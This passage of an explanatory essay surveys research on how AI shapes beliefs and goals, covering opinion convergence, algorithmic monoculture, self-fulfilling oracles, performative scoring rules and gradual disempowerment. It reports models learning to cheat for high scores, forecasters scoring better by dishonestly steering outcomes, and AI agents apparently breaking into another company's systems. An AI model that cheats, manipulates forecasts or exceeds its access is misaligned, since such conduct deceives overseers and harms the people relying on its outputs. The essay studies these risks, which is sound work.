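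With 100 people, the theorem's condition is met when trust on both sides is above 0.1. That threshold seems alarmingly low, but Qiu and colleagues note that people give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group. Real people also check facts elsewhere, and an AI system can learn from sources other than its users' opinions. The theorem is about facts, and it describes how people lose an independent check on their beliefs when they mistake their own opinions, repeated by an AI system, for a second opinion.

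The researchers also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people and the adviser they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. They were largely questions of value, so the simulation is about goals as well as facts. Over 200 rounds the simulated people converged, ending near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale between two extreme positions. But they could consult only an adviser that repeated their own views, and one model played every part.

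Their real data came from WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models through a free website over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in people's messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards on all three dates when the site switched to a newer version and there were enough data to check. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

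The researchers say they don't know why the drops happened. A new version might be better at certain tasks and so attract different questions. Someone who asks about fewer subjects may also have the same beliefs as before. The chat data suggest that something changes when a model does, but they aren't yet evidence about whether people lose track of reality or of their goals.

### What people write and think

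There is better evidence that language models have changed how people write. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) studied more than 15 million abstracts of biomedical papers. In 2024 the word "delves", a favourite of ChatGPT, appeared more than 25 times as often as earlier trends would have predicted. They used many such words to estimate that at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts were written with the help of a language model. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that words of this kind also became more common in academic talks and podcasts. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that a chatbot drafted, but others had probably picked the words up. Using these words more often does not affect facts or people's goals.

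Writing with a language model can also make people's ideas more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories better and more novel on average, but those stories were also more alike. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) found that essays became more alike when people wrote with a model tuned on human ratings, but not when they used an earlier model without that tuning. The convergence may therefore come from training models to give answers that raters like, rather than from predicting text as such. Neither experiment measured whether people got facts wrong or changed what they wanted.

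Language models can also shift people's opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, which is a value judgement. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those people argued more for that side and also leaned towards it in a survey afterwards. A model can also bring people closer to the truth on questions that are mostly about facts. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theories with specific evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

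### Taking the same advice

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno focus mainly on decisions. They use "AI delegation" to mean acting on an AI system's recommendation without much checking or comparison. Choosing a pension because a chatbot recommended it may be delegation, but asking the chatbot for background on the pension is not. They admit that most studies so far record what people say they do or would do, so nobody knows how common delegation is.

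If many people delegate to similar systems, their mistakes become similar. Suppose five doctors judge a scan independently and each is right 80% of the time. A majority of them will be right about 94% of the time. If all five instead follow a system that is right 90% of the time, each doctor improves, but the majority is now right only 90% of the time. When the system is wrong, all five agree, so no disagreement prompts them to look again. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) called this problem "algorithmic monoculture" and showed that a more accurate algorithm can leave everyone worse off when they all use it.

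*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical radiology department where junior doctors learn to read scans from an AI's annotations and senior doctors get out of practice. Both groups increasingly confirm what the AI suggests, and the AI then learns from their confirmations. The doctors lose track of the facts, but their goal is still the right diagnosis. A few scans that doctors read before seeing the AI's answer would work as a hold-out group, if the doctors were still skilled enough to read them well.

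Monoculture is not inevitable. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list several things that could weaken it, such as competing providers, models from different cultures, and users who distrust algorithms. A patient who can't afford a specialist may also make a better decision with a chatbot than without one. Their separate concern about goals is that users may adopt the values a model got from its developers or its training text, while thinking they are getting neutral information. This argument is plausible, but the multi-year studies needed to test it don't yet exist.

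### Training text about badly behaved AI

Much writing about AI, from novels to safety research, predicts that AI will deceive or attack its makers. Language models learn from this text. When a company tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model may behave like the AI assistants described in its training text. If so, the predictions would help cause the behavior they describe.

Language models can pick up behaviour from descriptions alone. Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on statements about fictional chatbots, such as that one of them answers in German. After training on enough rewordings of the statement, a model asked to play this chatbot replied in German, despite seeing no examples of this. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained models on invented documents claiming that the company's Claude models often cheat to get a high score. The documents contained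 no examples of cheating, but the models became more likely to do it. Further training of the kind used for commercial chatbots removed the most serious cheating.

The most direct test is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice and colleagues. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, from scratch on different mixtures of text. They gave the models scenarios and asked what an AI should do. A model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful option 45% of the time. Adding documents about AI behaving badly raised that figure, while adding documents about AI behaving well cut it to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

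The experiment supports the idea that training text affects how models behave, at least when small models answer questions about imaginary situations. It doesn't show that training text causes large models to misbehave in real work, which could have other explanations, such as training that rewards cheating. The experiment is relevant to the goals of the AI system, not those of the society that uses it.

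Developers can both warn people about bad AI behaviour and train safe models. People who read a warning may prevent the behaviour it predicts, which would make the warning self-defeating, while a model trained on the same text may become more likely to behave that way. A company can leave the warning out of its training data, or add many accounts of AI behaving well, while its engineers still read the warning.

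## Whether advanced AI could make the loss permanent

When institutions recovered from losses like these, something outside the feedback loop usually broke it. Hunger and reports from Mao's bodyguards exposed the false harvest figures, a one-day crash exposed the option formula, and borrowers who stopped paying exposed the default models. In the long-term version of the argument, capable AI could remove such outside forces or make them too weak to matter, and a society that had lost track of the facts or of its goals would never recover.

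Nobody can directly test whether advanced AI could make the loss permanent, because no society has yet handed most of its work and thinking to AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for policymakers, the evidence on risks from future AI comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Each version of the argument has one step that is supposed to make the loss permanent, and some of these steps are better supported than others.

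### Goals that are easy to measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't do this, because he can't quickly measure whether the help was any good. Machine learning is good at finding actions that raise a measured number, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't.

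Institutions would then pursue measures that stand in for their goals. A police force that wants people to be safe might train its systems to reduce complaints and make residents feel secure. At first the systems might do this by preventing crime, but in time they might do better on these measures by hiding failures and suppressing complaints.

So far this is ordinary goal displacement, which people can correct as long as they understand how a measure is failing. Crucially, Christiano argues that correcting it eventually becomes too complicated for people, so they hand the work over to more AI systems, which they also have to train on something measurable. The systems that check the crime figures would then be rewarded when the figures look good.

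Christiano argues for this without offering data. Events since 2019 fit the part about measurement, because AI has made some of its fastest progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check an answer. There is much less support for the crucial step, since people still replace bad measures, as the American Bar Association did when it began to separate full-time legal jobs from other work. Christiano also thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while. This makes his account hard to refute, since a prosperous society with good statistics fits both his account and the opposite view equally well.

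In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he gives another reason people might be unable to turn back. Once they have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers are powerful enough to stop them from trying.

### Institutions that no longer need people

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), institutions serve people partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because institutions depend on human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. A government that lives on workers' taxes needs healthy, educated workers even if its leaders don't care about them. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments could prosper without most people, who would lose their wages and could no longer threaten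 to stop working.

During the Great Leap Forward, hungry peasants grew less grain for the state, so even a leader indifferent to their suffering had a reason to change course. If machines had farmed the land, the famine would not have reduced the harvest, and such a leader would not have had that reason. Even so, the state's need for peasant labor was a weak protection, because many millions died before the policy changed.

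Labour's current share of income can't show how governments would behave if that share collapsed. Countries that depend on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. A government that doesn't need tax revenue from its citizens may therefore neglect their interests, but this isn't inevitable. However, oil states still need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, while a state with capable AI might not need them.

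This version is mainly about goals. People could know what was happening and still lack the power to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible" because they expect the protections to fail together. For example, voters might try to protect their wages through the state, but companies that profit from AI could spend some of that money influencing politicians and public opinion.

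### When errors spread faster than corrections

*The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, is more concerned with facts. It describes a loop in which people with good information can recognise and build better sources, while people with bad information find it harder to see what is wrong with theirs. Two things have slowed this loop in the past. Spreading falsehoods took human effort, and the worse the falsehoods became, the fewer people were willing to help. People also adapted by abandoning sources they no longer trusted and finding new ways to check information. The argument depends on the claim that AI could weaken both, because automation removes the need for willing helpers and AI may change what people read and hear faster than they can adapt.

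People who want to change a published record may need the cooperation of whoever writes it. Gamblers threatened the reporter Emanuel Fabian to get him to change an article, and he refused. If software had compiled the article, they would have needed only to find an input that changed its output.

Forethought's evidence is a set of historical examples, such as the Scientific Revolution for a good loop and cults that isolate their members for a bad one. These show that such loops exist, but not that AI would make one too fast to correct. Forethought itself thinks the result "could go either way". *Beware epistemic collapse*, a forum post, disagrees with an earlier paper's view that the overall effect will probably be positive. It accepts that the effect may be positive, but argues that people underestimate the work this would take.

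*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs: by persuading people, by thinking for them so that they lose the skill, and by learning from text and opinions that AI has already influenced. There is some experimental evidence for each, including the studies of chatbots and writing assistants described earlier. Yang and colleagues think these effects are likely to reinforce one another, which is crucial to their argument. For example, someone who has stopped practising her own judgement may be easier to persuade, and what she then writes may help train the next model. Demonstrating this reinforcement would mean following the same people through all the stages for years.

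MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises an economic model of one part of this process. When an engineer solves a problem herself, she often adds to what other engineers can learn. If an AI system gives her a good enough answer, she has less reason to do the work. In the model, modestly accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI can leave them worse off, because the shared stock of knowledge shrinks as people rely on AI.

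*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that human knowledge collapses in the model only if AI's accuracy passes a threshold and people respond by sharply cutting their own effort. Otherwise, capable AI and shared knowledge can coexist in the model. This was a reply to popular accounts, which claimed that the model proves collapse will happen. The theory alone doesn't determine how much people cut their effort, but researchers could measure it.

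Another risk is that checks remain but are no longer independent. Marchal and colleagues describe AI systems reporting news that other AI systems then take in and spread. A fact-checking program may then find a claim in ten places that all repeat the same mistaken report.

### A machine that only predicts

An AI system that only answers questions about the future, which researchers call an oracle, might seem safer than one that does more. Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is a story about a company that builds an oracle. The machine learns by reducing its prediction errors, and the characters argue about whether it will start choosing answers that come true because it gave them.

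Demski's readers disagreed about the same question. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that the machine would not look for self-fulfilling answers by default. It might know that the Predict-O-Matic exists and is usually right, but treat it like any other object in the world. He added that the machine can't know its answer while it is still working it out. Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models, so it would tend to merge the machine's way of making predictions with its description of how the Predict-O-Matic makes them, rather than store the same information twice. Maxwell answered that a file-compression program has no special insight into its own code.

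Lukas Finnveden gave a better argument, which doesn't depend on whether the machine has any concept of itself. If its developers score it on events that its forecasts have influenced, training will favour any version whose answers happen to come true, even when the answers themselves helped cause the outcome. He agreed that the machine probably wouldn't behave this way if its developers trained it only on data it could not have affected and then stopped training. The simulated recommender described earlier supports his argument, since it learned to shift people's tastes because its designers rewarded the result. Companies first train language models on text that mostly existed before them, but later train them on the reactions of people who have read their answers.

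Demski added that the machine and its users can arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction without either searching for one. For example, if a man often asks the machine what he will do next and then tends to do what it predicted, he becomes slightly more predictable. The machine then learns his habits better, and its answers make him more predictable still. A machine that searched for self-fulfilling answers would be a greater worry, because it could pick the one that gave it the best score.

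### Rewarding an honest forecast

Developers might try to prevent this by rewarding only honest forecasts. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. It is strictly proper if forecasters always get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. Squared error has this property when the forecast can't affect the outcome.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that proper scoring rules no longer guarantee honest forecasts when a forecast can affect the outcome. In its example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance p of a bank run, and the actual chance after publication is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The honest forecasts are the three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%, where the forecast equals the actual chance. The table compares them with two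 dishonest forecasts.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast that a run is certain gets the best score, even though it is false and makes the run far more likely than an honest forecast of 10% would.

A forecaster can score better by lowering the honest forecast of 10% to 9%. The chance of a run falls to 9.6%, so the forecast is slightly wrong, which adds only about 0.00004 to the squared error. But the lower forecast also makes runs rarer, and this steering reduces the error by about 0.003. Near an honest forecast, a small lie nearly always removes more error through steering than it adds through inaccuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, even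 where feedback is weak and only one honest forecast exists. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

For questions with two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can make the best forecast as close to honest as desired, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit. This is provably impossible with three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a simple class of rules for two-outcome questions that gives forecasters no reason to manipulate events. Plain retraining also tends to lead to an honest forecast, but at this bank a forecast of 90% is just as honest as one of 10%.

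### Asking a different question

A forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by predicting what will happen under each possible response. Suppose a government will impose social distancing only if it expects many COVID-19 cases, and distancing would prevent them. Whether the forecast is for many cases or few, the government's response will make it false. But a forecast of "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that this method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. The method doesn't help predict a bank run, because the depositors' response is the outcome being predicted.

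Conditional forecasts also need the right reward. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 10%. If the forecaster reports this honestly, doctors choose A, and her expected squared error is 0.24. If she falsely says that A never works, they choose B, and her error is only 0.09. Nobody discovers the lie, because nobody tries A. Boeken and colleagues show that it can help to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out and partly for accuracy. She would then lose most of her reward by lying, since far fewer patients would recover. This approach requires everyone to agree on what counts as a good result, which is easier for a cure than for most political decisions.

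Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed asking a machine to forecast only what would happen if nobody read its forecast. After the machine writes its forecast, a random device determines whether people get to read it. Perhaps 99 times out of 100, they do, and the machine gets no score. The other time, the forecast stays sealed until the outcome is known, and then the developers score it. The machine can't improve its score by influencing readers, because nobody reads the scored forecasts before the outcome is known.

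The drawback is that the answer describes a world where nobody reads it, which differs slightly from the one its readers live in. For the lender whose default rate was 0.2 + 0.5q, the machine might answer 20%, but 30% of the loans would default once the lender used that figure to set interest rates. The answer is still useful because it separates the borrowers' own risk from the risk the lender adds. But only about ten in 1,000 questions would produce a score, and a government might be unwilling to leave an urgent warning unread. The method also breaks down if many companies run similar machines, because even when nobody reads one machine's answer, people may be reading the others'.

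### Forecasts of an AI race

Forecasts about AI may also affect what they predict. Some people argue that predicting a race to build powerful AI brings one about, because each company or country speeds up when it expects its rivals to. Others hope that warnings about AI will make people careful enough to prevent the predicted harm.

A race can follow a forecast without being caused by it. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion plus 80% of what they expect the other to spend. If a forecaster predicts that each will spend $100 billion, each spends $90 billion, then $82 billion, then about $76 billion, as they see what the other is doing. If he predicts $20 billion, they spend $26 billion and then about $31 billion. Either way, they approach $50 billion because of how they respond to each other, and the forecast changes only how they get there. A forecast can determine whether a lasting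 race or a lasting calm follows only if companies respond as Merton's depositors do, hardly at all to a low number and strongly to a high one.

The "missile gap" is a partial precedent. In the late 1950s American officials forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Satellite photographs helped to correct the error, and by September 1961 American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The United States still deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The forecast helped to start a build-up that continued after an independent check disproved the forecast, although the two countries had other reasons to arm.

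In 2026 there were signs of the opposite effect. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to coordinate on slower progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed. But people had been warning about dangerous AI for years, and OpenAI paused after its own agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so it may have been responding to that attack more than to any forecast. The pause also lasted only two weeks, and OpenAI released a more powerful model in September.

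The same warning can both speed up the development of AI and slow it down. Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent two decades warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, yet Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up its development, partly by getting many people interested in it. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and neither he nor anyone else can know what would have happened without the warnings. There is only one AI industry to observe, so we can't compare companies that heard the forecasts with similar companies that didn't. The evidence is too weak to show whether forecasts have sped up AI development or slowed it down.

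### Resistance and cheap checks

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual decline leave out the people living through it, who interpret what is happening, argue about it and organise. In his view, these stories include feedback that worsens the damage but none that limits it. He thinks the greatest disruption may come before advanced AI exists, from people's reactions to its expected arrival, and he calls this a "social singularity". Such reactions could halt a trend, reverse it or turn it into open conflict.

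This is a strong objection to anyone who treats the decline as inevitable. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist, and argue that people's power to resist would shrink as institutions came to need them less. The earlier cases support both sides. The law schools' boycott helped change a ranking formula within months, but Yale was in a strong enough position to start it. When Peng Dehuai criticised the Great Leap Forward, Mao's response silenced other officials. Whether resistance works depends on whether people still have something that institutions need when they resist.

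AI can also supply the independent checks that earlier societies lacked. Mao had to rely on his bodyguards, but a government today can use software to estimate crops from satellite images without asking officials who might be afraid to give the true figure. A reader commenting on Forethought's article points out that much of what people call knowing things is really checking, such as tracing a claim to its source and seeing who relied on whom, and that AI could do far more of this than people have time for. If AI makes checking easier faster than it makes deception easier, the loop Forethought describes would run in the good direction. The checks would still need to come from systems with different data and owners, and someone with power would have to be willing to act on the results.

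People who expect the loss to be permanent often assume the step that would make it so. In *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in*, another forum post, groups of people hand their decisions and resources to different AI systems, whose feedback loops are by then "highly stable". The post gives no evidence for this stability. Grey and Segerie (2025) are more cautious in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They count disinformation that breaks up people's shared view of reality among the risks that could harm millions or billions of people but that societies can generally recover from. They treat the permanent disempowerment of humanity as a separate and worse danger.

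There is good reason to expect a society that loses track of the facts to recover. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, wrote that markets, democracies and international law can't function without "consensus reality". If that is true, losing it would harm powerful people too, so they would have a motive to restore it. Physical facts also continue to affect people whatever they believe, so a city that relies on an inflated harvest report can run short of food.

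A permanent loss is easier to imagine where no outside force pushes a society to correct its mistakes. If people slowly come to want what their machines can easily provide, they may never feel that anything has gone wrong. And if institutions no longer depend on people, even widespread and obvious suffering might not force them to change. Nobody can observe that a loss is permanent, but researchers could measure how long institutions take to find and correct their mistakes. If that time grew as institutions relied more on AI, it would be evidence that the outside forces were weakening.
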